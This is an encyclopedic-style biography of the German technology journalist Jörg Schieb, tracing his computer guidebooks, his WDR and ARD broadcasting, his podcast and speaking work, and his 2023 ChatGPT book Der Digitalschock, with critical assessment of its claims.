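# Jörg Schieb: German technology journalist, WDR digital expert and author on AI

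## From home computers to the internet: the guidebook author

Jörg Schieb is a German journalist and author who has explained computers, the internet and, more recently, artificial intelligence to a general audience since the 1980s. He has broadcast mostly for Westdeutscher Rundfunk (WDR), the public broadcaster for the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, and for ARD, the joint organisation of Germany's regional public broadcasters, which includes WDR and produces the national news programme Tagesschau. Broadcasters and event organisers call him a "digital expert", meaning a journalist who explains and assesses digital technology for lay people, not a researcher or an engineer. He also co-wrote *Der Digitalschock* ("The Digital Shock"), a 2023 book on ChatGPT and its consequences.

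Schieb was born in Osnabrück on 25 November 1964. The author page *Jörg Schieb* in EconBiz, a catalogue of economics literature that draws on German National Library data, lists him as a journalist, publicist and non-fiction author. It says he has written books and articles for computer magazines since the 1980s, but doesn't name the magazines. How he came to journalism is poorly documented, and the earliest firm records of his career are books about an operating system.

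### Computers without teachers

In the first half of the 1980s, computers became cheap enough for German families to buy. The British firm Amstrad released the CPC home computer in 1984, and the radio and television maker Schneider distributed it in Germany until 1988. museum-digital, an online catalogue of museum collections, gives its price as 1,498 marks, including a colour monitor and storage drive, and describes it as a serious competitor to the Commodore 64, especially in Europe.

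Buying a home computer was easier than knowing what to do with it. In October 1987 the German magazine *64'er* (1987) credited the Commodore 64 with opening the way for the country's young computer users, and recommended it to adults who wanted or had to keep up with technical progress. For many newcomers, it said, the computer was a "book with seven seals", a German idiom for something incomprehensible. The magazine made its money explaining Commodore machines, so it had an interest in both statements. Still, a whole branch of publishing was earning money from the same confusion.

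One of the firms in it was Data Becker of Düsseldorf. According to C64-Wiki's *Data Becker*, the brothers Achim and Harald Becker, sons of a car dealer in the city, founded the company in January 1981, and it published books and software for the Commodore machines, the Atari, the Amiga and the PC until it closed in 2014. Its books included guidebooks (in German, *Ratgeber*), practical manuals that teach how to use a program or an operating system. Buyers who had no computer course and no colleague to ask could follow the book at the keyboard and type in what was on the page.

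### The CP/M books

The first books by Schieb in the library records are two he wrote with Elmar A. Weiler for the publisher Data Becker. Both are about CP/M, an operating system made by the American company Digital Research. An operating system manages the disks and files and starts all other programs. CP/M mattered to home computer owners because a lot of existing software ran on it. Schieb and Weiler's 260-page *Das CP-M-Trainingsbuch zum CPC* (1985) taught it to CPC owners, and the German National Library's copy is already a second edition.

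The companion volume covered the Commodore 128. Abacus Software printed it for the United States in March 1986 as Schieb and Weiler's *CP/M User's Guide* (1986). C64-Wiki's *Abacus Software* describes the firm as the publisher of Data Becker's American editions. Schieb and Weiler signed the foreword in Düsseldorf in November 1985, the month Schieb turned 21.

On the first page of the first chapter they write, "We don't know how familiar you are with computers", and so they begin by explaining what a computer is. They then describe the keyboard, with the small marks on the F and J keys that guide the fingers, followed by the screen and the printer. The pages on printers also give buying advice. A dot-matrix printer is cheap and fast, while a daisy-wheel printer is slower and needs costly maintenance but is the one to consider for letters. An ink-jet is quiet but useless for invoices in triplicate,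 because nothing strikes the paper hard enough to go through carbon sheets. Prices are in dollars, which suggests that Abacus adapted the text for its American buyers, so some of the wording may not be the authors' own.

Schieb and Weiler then explain how a machine that works only with electric current can hold a number or a letter, the part a beginner would have found hardest. Their explanation requires no mathematics beyond counting. They start with a light bulb, where on stands for 1 and off for 0. With only these two digits, counting past 1 requires another place, so two becomes 10, three becomes 11 and four becomes 100. Each further place doubles the number of possible values, so eight places, called a byte, can represent 256. For text, they compare the computer to a person using a dictionary. A table assigns a number to every character, and the computer looks up the number for the letter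 T when the user types it and reverses the procedure when it prints.

CP/M itself appears only after that. The second chapter explains what a program and an operating system are. In the third, the reader copies a diskette, with separate instructions for one and two disk drives, and learns to list and find files. Later chapters cover the commands one by one, including passwords for files and a copying program called PIP, which has its own chapter. Each of the first six chapters ends with a summary, and the main text ends with an alphabetical reference to 31 commands.

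The book also goes beyond the beginner's level. More than seventy pages list the Z-80 ROM, the built-in code for the processor on which CP/M ran, and another chapter covers assemblers, tools for writing programs in the processor's own instructions. Few readers who needed the light bulb in chapter one are likely to have used those pages. Data Becker seems to have wanted one book for both newcomers and hobby programmers.

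The authors praise the Commodore's keyboard and find working with a bad one "about as inviting as eating in a dirty restaurant". They tell people who expect GEM, a new mouse-operated system, to replace CP/M that they will have to wait a few more years. In a way they were right, since Microsoft's MS-DOS displaced CP/M, not GEM. When they introduce the keyboard, they remark that it would be nice simply to tell the computer what to calculate, but that this is "still a few years down the road".

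### From DOS to Windows 95

By the early 1990s Schieb was writing for another publisher, Sybex, and about another machine, the PC. His second American title, *Up and Running with DR DOS 5.0* (1991), a 134-page paperback from Sybex's US company, introduced readers to Digital Research's competitor to MS-DOS. Users typed commands on both systems, as on CP/M, and much of what Schieb had been teaching since 1985 still applied.

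He, or Sybex, varied the form in the German books of the following year. Schieb's *DOS 5.0 ganz einfach* (1992) ("DOS 5.0 made easy") combined a quick course for people who wanted to start at once with longer learning sections for later. His *QuickStart Windows 3.1* (1992) introduced beginners to Windows in 20 steps over 160 pages. In a second Schieb book on Windows 3.1, also from 1992, readers could start from a task ("What must I do to ...?") or look up a command whose purpose was unclear.

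Two more books on Windows 3.1 followed, bringing Schieb's total on that version to four within three years. *Jörg Schiebs Windows-Tricks* (1993) contained 472 pages of tips and applications. Sybex put Schieb's name in the title, which a publisher does when it expects the name to sell. The second book (1994) had 269 pages.

This pattern explains much about how a guidebook author comes to publish so many titles. The books carry version numbers on their covers, and a book on Windows 3.1 lost most of its use when Windows 95 arrived, so the publisher needed a new one. In the meantime, it could sell the same knowledge in books of several sizes, to nervous beginners and to users who already managed but wanted shortcuts.

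Schieb wrote *Das Windows-95-Buch* (1996) with Christian Lehnert and Mirko Müller. It had 1,293 pages and a CD-ROM. By contrast, his *Computer & Internet* (2004), which the Augsburg publisher Weltbild brought out with the subtitle "easy and understandable", is a general introduction of 312 pages, with photographs and drawings by Sascha Wuillemet. Its title doesn't name a software version, and the book treats the computer and the internet as a single subject, as they were for beginners by then.

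### More than 130 titles?

Event organisers who book Schieb as a speaker give much larger numbers than this handful of books. According to b-future's speaker biography, he has published more than 130 titles, and their combined circulation exceeds 2 million. Buyers came from many countries, it adds, "even in the USA". Digital X's speaker page, *Jörg Schieb*, also mentions more than 130 titles and American sales, but gives no circulation figure. The two texts are so similar, even listing the same five newspapers and magazines, that they probably share one original, most likely Schieb's own, and should not be treated as independent sources.

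Two US editions, published five years apart by different publishers, support the American part of the claim. They don't establish how many copies were sold.

The evidence for the 130 titles is thinner. The records described so far cover ten separate books, but they are only a sample, so they can neither confirm nor refute the figure. Spread over the twenty years from 1985 to 2004, 130 titles would mean six or seven a year. Three of the ten books appeared in 1992, all of them short or medium in length and two of them on the same program. With co-authors and material that could be reused from one book to the next, six or seven a year seems possible.

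The number of titles Schieb has published depends on whether new editions count separately. *Das Windows-95-Buch* is the clearest example. The 1996 volume was already an expanded new edition. The library of Vienna's museum of technology lists a 1997 copy of Schieb, Lehnert and Müller's *Das Windows 95 Buch* as the fourth edition, with the same ISBN and 35 more pages, for a total of 1,328. It is essentially one book, but counting editions rather than ISBNs would make it as many as four titles.

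Translations have a similar effect. The guide for the Commodore 128 has a German copyright and an American edition, and CPCWiki, a reference site for CPC users, lists a Danish CP/M book by Schieb and Weiler from 1987, probably a version of their training book. Two German books could thus become four titles. The two German books presumably also shared a lot of text, since CP/M worked in much the same way on both machines.

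Schieb, Lehnert and Müller can each rightly include the Windows 95 book in their own list of titles, but adding up the three lists would count it three times. The difference is larger when counting copies, because a successful 1,300-page volume by three people adds its whole print run to each person's "total circulation" unless somebody divides it.

Other errors make a catalogue count too low, because foreign cataloguers have struggled with the umlaut in Schieb's first name. The Abacus title page spells the name "Jorg" and the DR DOS book "Joerg". The Computer History Museum in California lists the Abacus edition under "Jhorg", as Schieb and Weiler's *C-128* (1985). A bookseller's entry for the same ISBN has the same misspelling, but it gives the title as *Commodore 128 Cp-M* and the year as 1986, and it omits Weiler. A search for "Jörg Schieb" can miss such entries, while a careless search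 under all the spellings would find this book twice.

Properly checking the figure of 130 titles would require a complete list from the German National Library, with editions and translations sorted out by hand. The figure of 2 million copies, an average of roughly 15,000 per title, is weaker because library catalogues do not record sales. Its only source is b-future, and it has not been checked against the publishers' accounts. "Circulation" could also mean copies printed rather than sold.

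Both biographies say that his guidebooks of the 1980s and 1990s introduced people "especially" to the internet, but the nine books from those decades described above are all about operating systems, and the first title in the sample to mention the internet is from 2004. He may well have written internet guides in the 1990s that are missing from the sample, but operating systems were clearly a large part of his work.

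### Newspapers and magazines

Schieb's early journalism is harder to trace than his books. The b-future and Digital X biographies name the same five publications: the national daily *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ), the business daily *Handelsblatt*, the business weekly *WirtschaftsWoche*, and the magazines *Der Spiegel* and *Stern*. Both add that he was one of the first to write about the internet in the FAZ. This could mean that he was among the first at that newspaper, as b-future's wording suggests, or among the first journalists in Germany, which would be a much bigger distinction. Neither biography gives a headline or a date, so the claim is hard to assess. The newspapers' archives could settle it, but they have not been checked.

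Schieb was certainly working as a commentator by the mid-1990s. His book *Ansichten eines Computerexperten* ("Views of a Computer Expert", 1995) collects his observations of the PC scene in 132 pages of commentaries, interviews and *Glossen*, the short satirical pieces of German newspapers. The library entry does not record where they first appeared, so the collection cannot confirm any of the five names. Unlike the other books, it teaches no commands and instead gives Schieb's opinions about computers and the people who make and use them. Sybex evidently believed enough readers would buy it for those opinions. At about the same time, according to b-future, ARD and WDR became his main employers.

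## Digital expert at WDR and ARD, columnist and blogger

Since the mid-1990s, Schieb has mostly worked in a shorter form than the guidebook, which takes several hundred pages to teach a program. When hackers steal customer data, for example, a television news segment has a few minutes to explain what happened and whether viewers should worry.

### What a digital expert does

German journalists use the verb *einordnen* for putting news in context. Schieb uses it in the blurb for his podcast, which appears in Rephonic's podcast database entry *Digidigitech*. Three English versions of his biography probably translate the same verb. On b-future's page he "contextualizes" current events, on the booking platform Expert Marketplace he "assesses" them, and Digital X uses the phrase "critically classify."

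On *Aktuelle Stunde*, WDR's regional news programme, a digital expert comes on when a story about technology needs explaining, and answers the presenter's questions. Presenters lead viewers through the broadcast, while editors choose the stories and decide how much time each one gets. Catherine Vogel and Michael Dietz were the presenters shown when WDR put the programme on the cover of its magazine in early 2020. The *Aktuelle Stunde* team had moved into WDR's new Cologne newsroom, under Stefan Brandenburg, in late November 2019.

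Schieb speaks as a reporter who follows many fields, whereas a professor in his role would speak from research in one. This breadth helps on the evening of an event, when somebody has to comment sensibly before any study exists. It helps less with technical questions, where he depends on specialists' findings.

Schieb's booking page on Expert Marketplace prints two testimonials. Ulrich Spies, a former director of the Adolf Grimme Prize, a leading German television award, admires how vividly Schieb presents complicated subjects. The ARD presenter Frank Plasberg admires how consistently Schieb keeps up with rapid developments. A booking page can be expected to print only praise, but both men praise his skills as a journalist and neither credits him with technical discoveries.

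It is unclear whether Schieb is an employee or a freelancer. Digital X calls him "ARD Digital Expert", which doesn't specify his type of contract. According to b-future, he works "primarily" for ARD and WDR, so he may have other clients. Expert Marketplace also lists appearances on two programmes of ZDF, Germany's other national public broadcaster. These are consistent with freelance work, but talk shows also invite other broadcasters' staff.

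### Regional news, Angeklickt and the national programmes

*Aktuelle Stunde* was more than ten years old when Schieb began working mainly for ARD and WDR. Berke (1983), in *Premiere für die „Aktuelle Stunde“*, reviewed its first two editions and asked in the headline whether the new programme had more packaging than content. Werner Sonne, who was responsible for the programme, told Berke that it would have no fixed division by region and that the day's events would determine its shape. Such a programme needs people it can call on at short notice, and Schieb became one of them for digital subjects, though the year of his first appearance is uncertain.

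Schieb has his own weekly segment on WDR television, *Angeklickt* ("Clicked"), which the news channel Tagesschau24 has also carried. Expert Marketplace calls it a "column", and it resembles a newspaper column in that the same person returns every week under the same title. He presumably also has more say over the subject than when a newsroom calls him about a breaking story.

b-future and Expert Marketplace both describe *Angeklickt* in the present tense, in almost the same words. Neither page is dated, but Expert Marketplace lists *Der Digitalschock*, so someone must have updated that profile in 2023 or later, and the segment was probably still running around then. It is unclear whether it still runs in 2026, since speaker biographies often stay online after the jobs they describe have ended.

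From 2011 to 2014 Schieb also contributed to *ARD Ratgeber: Internet*, a consumer advice programme on national television that has since gone off the air. Of all his broadcasting work, this was closest to the books he had written for Data Becker and Sybex.

Schieb has explained digital subjects on the national news programme *Tagesschau*, on ARD's longer evening programme *Tagesthemen* and on the late-night *Nachtmagazin*. An expert on the news usually has time for one explanation and perhaps one piece of advice. Expert Marketplace also lists *Phoenix Runde*, a discussion programme on the public news channel Phoenix, and the talk shows of Sandra Maischberger on ARD and Markus Lanz on ZDF. On these programmes, other guests can contradict him, and he also has to defend his opinions.

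The remaining television programmes on the list, ARD's and ZDF's morning programmes and WDR's *Hier und Heute*, are lighter. The list also includes *Der Netzkenner*, which is Schieb's own YouTube channel, not a television programme. Because the list gives no dates, readers can't tell a single interview from twenty years of regular work. b-future describes him as "in high demand" on various radio stations but doesn't name any.

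The profile lists one prize for his television work, a computer science journalism award in 2016, without naming the winning broadcast.

### Blog, podcasts and schieb.de

Schieb also wrote for *Digitalistan*, WDR's blog on digital life, and worked on *COSMO Tech*, a podcast from WDR's radio station COSMO. It was running in 2019 and has apparently ended. A listener who reviewed Schieb's own podcast, *Digidigitech*, regretted that *COSMO Tech* no longer existed and welcomed his podcast as a very good successor.

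Schieb publishes *Digidigitech* and the website schieb.de under his own name. His blurb promises the most important digital topics every week, his view of them and, last, "a bit of service", meaning things people should know to avoid traps. Such advice had made up nearly all of the content of his guidebooks.

Two podcast episodes show how he moves from an event to an explanation. Rephonic lists them without dates, but one is almost certainly about 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The accompanying article on schieb.de is headlined "Reasons for the global IT outages", and the episode has the broader title "Why digitisation makes us so vulnerable".

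The other episode, from about the same time, is on location data. Its title calls such data, and the movement profiles that companies can build from it, "very revealing". In the article's headline, Schieb addresses readers directly, saying that apps are taking and selling *your* location data. This makes a story about an obscure data trade personal, and a reader who gets that far will want to know which settings to change. Below both episodes he links to the Schieb App, which offers "tips, hacks and background".

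The episode before these two was about Apple's Vision Pro headset. According to its title, photos and above all videos gain "a completely new intensity". The title has the enthusiasm of someone trying out a new device and contains no social criticism. The notes for the two later episodes still have the label "Article about Vision Pro" above their links, evidently copied from the earlier episode. Such slips happen when one person does everything, but this one doesn't prove that Schieb writes all of schieb.de himself.

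The podcast has not always come out "every week". Rephonic counts 37 episodes in the three years since it began, compared with about 150 for a weekly podcast, and gives its frequency as twice a month. The four latest episodes listed all appear to date from July 2024, so Schieb kept to a weekly schedule for at least a while. The audience is hard to judge. The podcast had 4.8 out of 5 stars, but from only 13 ratings, and ranked 212th among technology podcasts on Apple's German chart. One reviewer recommended it for people who aren't typical technology enthusiasts, the same audience Schieb has on television.

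Schieb also offers *Schieb Plus*, with news and tips every week. German media often use "Plus" for a paid subscription, but Rephonic lists no price, so it is unclear whether readers, advertisers or his other work fund schieb.de. It is also unclear when the site started. His Expert Marketplace profile mentions a 2002 nomination for the Grimme Online Award, a German prize for internet publications, but doesn't identify schieb.de as the nominated work.

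His printed columns are less well documented. According to Expert Marketplace's introduction, he still writes for the *FAZ* and other papers, while Digital X puts this work in the past. The past tense is more plausible, since according to Expert Marketplace's longer biography, he started at the papers before moving to broadcasting.

According to b-future, *Angeklickt* has in recent years dealt with how digitisation affects society. The podcast supports this, but only as a shift in the balance between commentary and practical advice. Schieb was already publishing opinions about the computer world in 1995, and in 2024 he was still giving tips and trying out headsets.

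### Speaker and moderator

Schieb also gives talks and moderates panels. Expert Marketplace offers him to business customers only. Its listing has a heading for his rates, which indicates paid work, but gives no amount. He speaks in German and needs a projector, a headset and an Apple notebook.

The platform relies heavily on his television work to promote him. Both b-future and Expert Marketplace present his on-screen experience as the reason he can handle a demanding panel. His reputation from public broadcasting thus helps him get private bookings.

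This matters because his list of references includes Microsoft, Deutsche Bank, the state of North Rhine-Westphalia and the federal ministry for transport and digital affairs, alongside the charity Caritas, the Heinz Nixdorf Forum and various towns. A digital expert will sooner or later have to assess Microsoft's products or the government's digital policy on air. If Microsoft or the government has paid him, viewers have a reason to want to know.

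How serious the conflict is depends on what he did for each client, when, and for how much, which the list omits. WDR is also on the list, so it may cover everyone he has ever worked for, not only clients who booked a talk. Moderating one panel for a ministry years ago would hardly compromise a journalist, but regular fees from a company he reports on would be a real problem. Publishing the names is better than hiding them, but they are on a booking page, which event organisers read and most television viewers don't. His type of contract also matters, because employees usually need their employer's permission for outside work, while freelancers have more freedom.

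Schieb's talks have moved a long way from DOS commands. The two at the top of the list are about AI. Of the other four, one is about cybersecurity and still promises to teach people "how to deal with" hackers and security breaches. In another, Schieb treats the internet as a "climate killer" and asks how to make digital life fit for the future. In a third, he asks whether the metaverse, the idea of a shared virtual world, is a "brave new world or spectre". "The digital continent", the most political of the talks, is about how the internet is taking power away from the state.

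## How AI became a main subject of his work

Schieb had covered digital subjects at WDR and ARD for more than 25 years when the American company OpenAI opened ChatGPT, a chatbot (a program that answers in ordinary language), to the public in November 2022. He had very probably reported on artificial intelligence (AI) before then, but it is uncertain when he first did so, and his earliest well-documented work on AI came after ChatGPT's release. In early 2023 he and Peter N. Posch were already writing *Der Digitalschock* (2023), a book for general readers about how chatbots work and what they would change.

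Schieb and Posch write in the preface that computer systems had long controlled parts of people's lives in the background, for instance by determining who gets a loan or what appears in a phone's timeline. With ChatGPT, people could try such a system for themselves.

The publisher's blurb for Schieb and Posch's book calls both men "Digitalexperten", Schieb's usual label, and doesn't give Posch's profession. The two write as "we" from the first page, so it is hard to tell which of their shared opinions began with Schieb.

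### Not the big bang but the tipping point

At the start of the preface, Schieb and Posch write that fire, Edison's light bulb and Gutenberg's printing press each divided time into a before and an after, and that chatbots, which "simply change everything", are now doing the same. A few lines later they make a more modest claim, attributing the change to AI in general and calling ChatGPT only the "proof of concept" that AI can be useful in daily life. They describe ChatGPT as the tipping point rather than the big bang, because AI systems existed before it, and say that from now on there will be no everyday life without AI.

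The turning point in the book is the start of mass use, not an invention. As their main evidence, Schieb and Posch cite how fast ChatGPT grew. It had 100 million users in less than two months, while TikTok had needed nine months and Instagram two years. But many of those people may only have been curious, and two months is too short to tell whether they stayed. Schieb and Posch therefore also argue that using AI would become a habit. Microsoft and Google were building it into their office programs, which millions of people use all day, so people would quickly get used to the convenience and then accept AI in other parts of their lives.

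The preface was largely right on this point. *DevDay 2026 Recap* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users. But most people in the world are not among them, so the preface's words "everywhere" and "omnipresent" are still too strong.

The first chapter also overstates how sudden the change was. It calls what ChatGPT could do "completely unthinkable" a year earlier, although the *Guardian* had printed an essay by GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, in September 2020. It may well have been unthinkable to most German readers, but specialists had seen it coming, as the chapter acknowledges elsewhere.

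### Why ChatGPT caught on

OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as an experiment, not a mass-market product, and its staff had not expected the rush. Schieb and Posch quote an *MIT Technology Review* interview with Jan Leike, who led the company's team for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Leike called the response overwhelming and said he would like to understand better what was driving it.

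According to Schieb and Posch, ChatGPT succeeded because anyone could try it for free, in plain language, without knowing anything about technology. Few people can program, they write, and even fewer know how to build an AI system, but everyone can talk and listen. A user might start with a simple question, move on to harder ones and then ask for names for a new chocolate shop.

They test this explanation against the voice assistants Siri, Alexa and Cortana, which people can also talk to but which never set off a comparable boom. They say the assistants are fairly expensive, especially for several rooms, and rather slow to understand. The argument about price fits Alexa's loudspeakers but not Siri, which Apple supplied with the iPhone at no extra charge. Being free and taking spoken requests was evidently not enough. The assistants had too narrow a range, since they could set a timer but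 not translate a letter, or summarise a report and then discuss it.

Schieb had long waited for a computer that people could simply talk to, which he and Weiler had already wished for in their CP/M book. Guidebooks like his had existed largely because users had to click through nested submenus. He and Posch now write that office software works on request, without that clicking.

He didn't give up the genre, though. Readers who register on the book's website with a voucher code from the preface get detailed instructions for using ChatGPT and some "hacks". The site also offers free updates, because the authors expect parts of the book to be out of date by the time people read it.

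### The pages ChatGPT wrote

The first chapter opens with someone who types a question into a search engine and can't tell which of the many answers is right. It proposes asking an AI instead to get reliable, concrete answers. It then compares ChatGPT to a "super-brain", credits it with a personality and suggests asking it about its favourite colour or whether it has ever been in a bar.

On the third page, Schieb and Posch reveal that ChatGPT wrote all this. They had asked it for an introduction to a non-fiction book about ChatGPT for general readers. The introduction had to be exactly 1,900 characters long, be humorous and arouse curiosity. The text appeared seconds later, and they made only "minimal corrections" to give it a more individual touch.

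It is a good trick because readers judge the two-page opening as they would any author's before they learn that ChatGPT wrote it. By then, they have seen for themselves that ChatGPT can write fluently.

The trick is less convincing as a demonstration of precision. The printed passage has about 2,500 characters with spaces, and over 2,000 without them. It seems more likely that ChatGPT missed the target by a wide margin than that Schieb and Posch changed more than they suggest. Language models, the programs behind such chatbots, process text in chunks that are often several letters long, and the early ones were bad at counting characters. Schieb and Posch don't comment on the length, although it would have been a good example of an instruction that ChatGPT could not follow.

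The passage is also wrong about ChatGPT, at least according to Schieb and Posch themselves. Seven pages after ChatGPT's text attributes a personality to it, they write that it has none and feels nothing. They add that it never gets tired, though its servers are sometimes overloaded. They attribute the impression that it has a personality to the experience of using a chatbot, and don't mention that their own opening encouraged it. The passage also raises the prospect of reliable answers, but a few pages later they describe a chatbot getting a fact wrong in its own advertisement.

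Schieb and Posch were less careful with another text by ChatGPT. They write that the easiest way to find out what it can do is to ask it, and they print its nine-point answer. They call this "a long list" and use it to explain why people expect so much of chatbots. The last point is that ChatGPT can analyze images and recognize objects and faces. OpenAI only began to offer image analysis in ChatGPT in the autumn of 2023, after Schieb and Posch had described the unfinished race between Google and Microsoft. A warning would have been more useful, since a chatbot can be wrong about itself as easily as about anything else.

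The authors say that humans wrote the rest of the book, "manufactory, so to speak". ChatGPT couldn't have written it, they say, because its training ended in April 2021 and it had no information about later events. That would have kept it from writing about the events of early 2023, but hardly from drafting the pages on the history of chatbots or on the Turing test, which examines whether a person in conversation can tell a machine from a human.

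### "Chatbots calculate probabilities"

Schieb's explanation of how chatbots work is short enough for television. He and Posch write that chatbots constantly calculate rather than think, working out first what the user might mean and then what answer the user wants to see. ChatGPT tries to show what is "probably" the best answer and phrases it smoothly, but it doesn't "know" the answer.

This is a fair simplification with one important gap. A language model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The probability applies to the wording, not to the truth of the statement, so a false sentence can be a very likely continuation. A reader who takes "probably the best answer" literally might think that ChatGPT had weighed the evidence. The phrase about what the user wants to see is more accurate than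 it looks, because OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers.

A note in brackets then adds that this is only researchers' current opinion and that nobody is certain, but it doesn't explain what the doubt is about. Researchers know that the programs calculate, since they built them to do so. They disagree about whether such calculation can amount to knowledge or understanding. Brains might calculate too, so the fact that a program calculates doesn't settle the question. The flat statement that chatbots don't think therefore claims more than the explanation supports, and the note is more careful.

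The story of Google's chatbot Bard illustrates the gap between what is likely and what is true. According to Schieb and Posch, ChatGPT's success had caused near panic at Google, which earned about 150 billion dollars a year from its search engine. If a chatbot gave people the answer directly, they might no longer want a list of websites. Google declared a "code red" and brought its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, back into the discussions.

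Google presented Bard in early February 2023. In a short promotional clip, someone asks which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. Bard's answers included the false claim that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Very Large Telescope had taken the first such picture in 2004. The claim sounds plausible, and apparently nobody at Google checked it before publishing the clip.

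Schieb and Posch expected search engines to use chatbots to give a direct answer where that makes sense, and to list websites where it doesn't. Microsoft had already built ChatGPT into its search engine Bing, and Schieb and Posch were sure that Google would have to follow, which it has since done.

### Overestimated at first, underestimated later

Later in the chapter, Schieb and Posch discuss a rule of thumb, usually named after the American futurist Roy Amara, that people overestimate the effects of new technology in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. They attribute the overestimation to unforeseen difficulties, which slow a technology down after companies have invested with high hopes. People underestimate the long-run effects, they argue, because they find it hard to imagine a society in which everybody already uses the technology.

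Their example is the internet. Its creators wanted an indestructible data network and, later, quick access to knowledge. Nobody foresaw mass surveillance, the commercial exploitation of data or the popularity of cat videos. The example supports the second half of the rule better than the first, and shows that people can misjudge the kind of effect as well as its size.

The rule appears in two versions that don't quite match. In the first, people misjudge the near and the distant future at the same time. In the second, they expect too much at the start and later, once they use the technology every day, fail to notice how much it has changed. Both may be true, but only the first helps someone trying to judge ChatGPT in 2023. Even that version doesn't define how long the short run lasts, so almost any outcome would fit it.

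The rule also fits poorly with the preface's claim that chatbots change everything and nothing can stop them now. The rule is a warning against that sort of early enthusiasm. Another example is the forecast that AI would be a million times more powerful in ten years, which Schieb and Posch repeat from engineers at Nvidia, the maker of the chips for most AI systems. That works out at a fourfold increase every year, but nobody can check it without a definition of "powerful". Schieb and Posch do draw a sensible conclusion from the rule, which is to look at new technology critically and think about its long-term effects early.

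### Work, fakes and rules

The bookseller Schweitzer Online lists all seven chapter headings of *Der Digitalschock*. The headings show the book's positions on several disputed questions, but not the reasons for them.

The headings on work are optimistic. According to them, AI mainly affects mental work but won't cause mass unemployment, and the introduction of the PC also frightened people. One section is about a four-day week without loss of pay, "financed by AI". For that to happen, machines would have to be productive enough, and employers would have to pass the gains on to their staff as free time instead of keeping them as profit or cutting prices.

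The sociologist Cornelius Schubert expressed a similar view on unemployment in a WDR studio discussion, which TU Dortmund's *What jobs can be replaced by AI?* summarises. Schubert also compares AI with the arrival of computers in the 1980s. AI can more easily replace jobs with a lot of routine work, but in most cases the job survives and people and machines divide the work differently. There could still be a lot of disruption, because a firm that needs fewer hours for the same work can keep every type of job and hire fewer people.

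The chapter on disinformation is much gloomier. Its title begins "Reality disappears", and its last section is called "The end of truth". It covers deepfakes (realistic pictures, videos or recordings made or altered with AI), chatbots as a "turbo" for fake news, and chats with simulated historical figures, including Hitler and Goebbels. But the authors distinguish "functional" from "dysfunctional" uses, so they evidently didn't regard the technology as harmful in itself.

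A later technology-assessment report, *Rechtliche und gesellschaftliche Herausforderungen und Potenziale von Deepfakes* (Madeira and Albrecht, 2025), also covers both kinds, including art, education and advertising as well as politics and false identities. It also has a section on sexualised violence, revenge pornography and the defamation of individuals. No heading in Schieb and Posch's book mentions these dangers. Their headings are about whether the public can tell what is true, a natural worry for a journalist, but a faked pornographic video harms the person shown in it whether or not anyone believes it.

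Schieb and Posch want regulation of AI, an ethics commission for it and a debate across society. They ask whom AI serves and, elsewhere, whether it will be for everyone or create new monopolies. According to the blurb, new rules are necessary partly because it is getting harder to tell what AI has made from what people have made. When they called for regulation in 2023, the European Union had already been working on its AI Act for two years.

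Loss of control over AI, the fear that people might no longer be able to steer or stop very capable systems, has no heading of its own. The first chapter mentions extreme danger once, quoting Elon Musk's view that AI is more dangerous than the atomic bomb. It sets this beside praise for AI as the coolest thing since the iPhone and adds that "somehow everyone is right", which is good-humoured but avoids the question. Alignment does get a section, but its heading, "Clever AI makes things easier for us", sounds more like convenience than control, even though the man quoted on ChatGPT's success ran a team working on alignment.

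The book's reception is poorly documented. Schweitzer Online carries the publisher's description but no reviews, so it is unclear whether critics objected to any of this.

### After the book

Schieb later started an AI newsletter called *Superkraft KI* ("Superpower AI"). Ghost's *Superkraft KI by Jörg Schieb*, an entry in a directory of online publications, gives its motto as "Understand AI. Apply AI." He posted a "Coming soon" notice on 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament approved the AI Act. The first article followed three days later, with a headline describing the Act as "imperfect, but important".

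His position had changed little since the book, where he had asked for regulation in general, but now he was supporting a specific law, with reservations. The headline doesn't show whether he found the Act too strict or too weak. The research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch reached a similar-sounding verdict in *The AI Act* (2025), calling the law an important initiative with "major flaws". It is concerned about fundamental rights, and its examples include car insurers whose automated systems charge people different premiums despite almost identical profiles, and authorities that use AI to monitor public spaces.

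The Act has since given the EU much firmer tools than an ethics commission. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026), the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can also restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

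Schieb continued to cover other subjects alongside AI, as his podcast episodes from the summer of 2024 show. As a speaker, however, he had made AI his main offer by March 2026, when Expert Marketplace listed his talk "AI: The biggest revolution since the introduction of electricity" at the top of his profile. He had already compared AI to Edison's light bulb in the 2023 preface, so his public estimate of its importance seems not to have changed much. It is harder to tell whether his view of the risks has changed, because the talk's title doesn't mention them and it is unclear whether he has discussed losing control over AI since the book.
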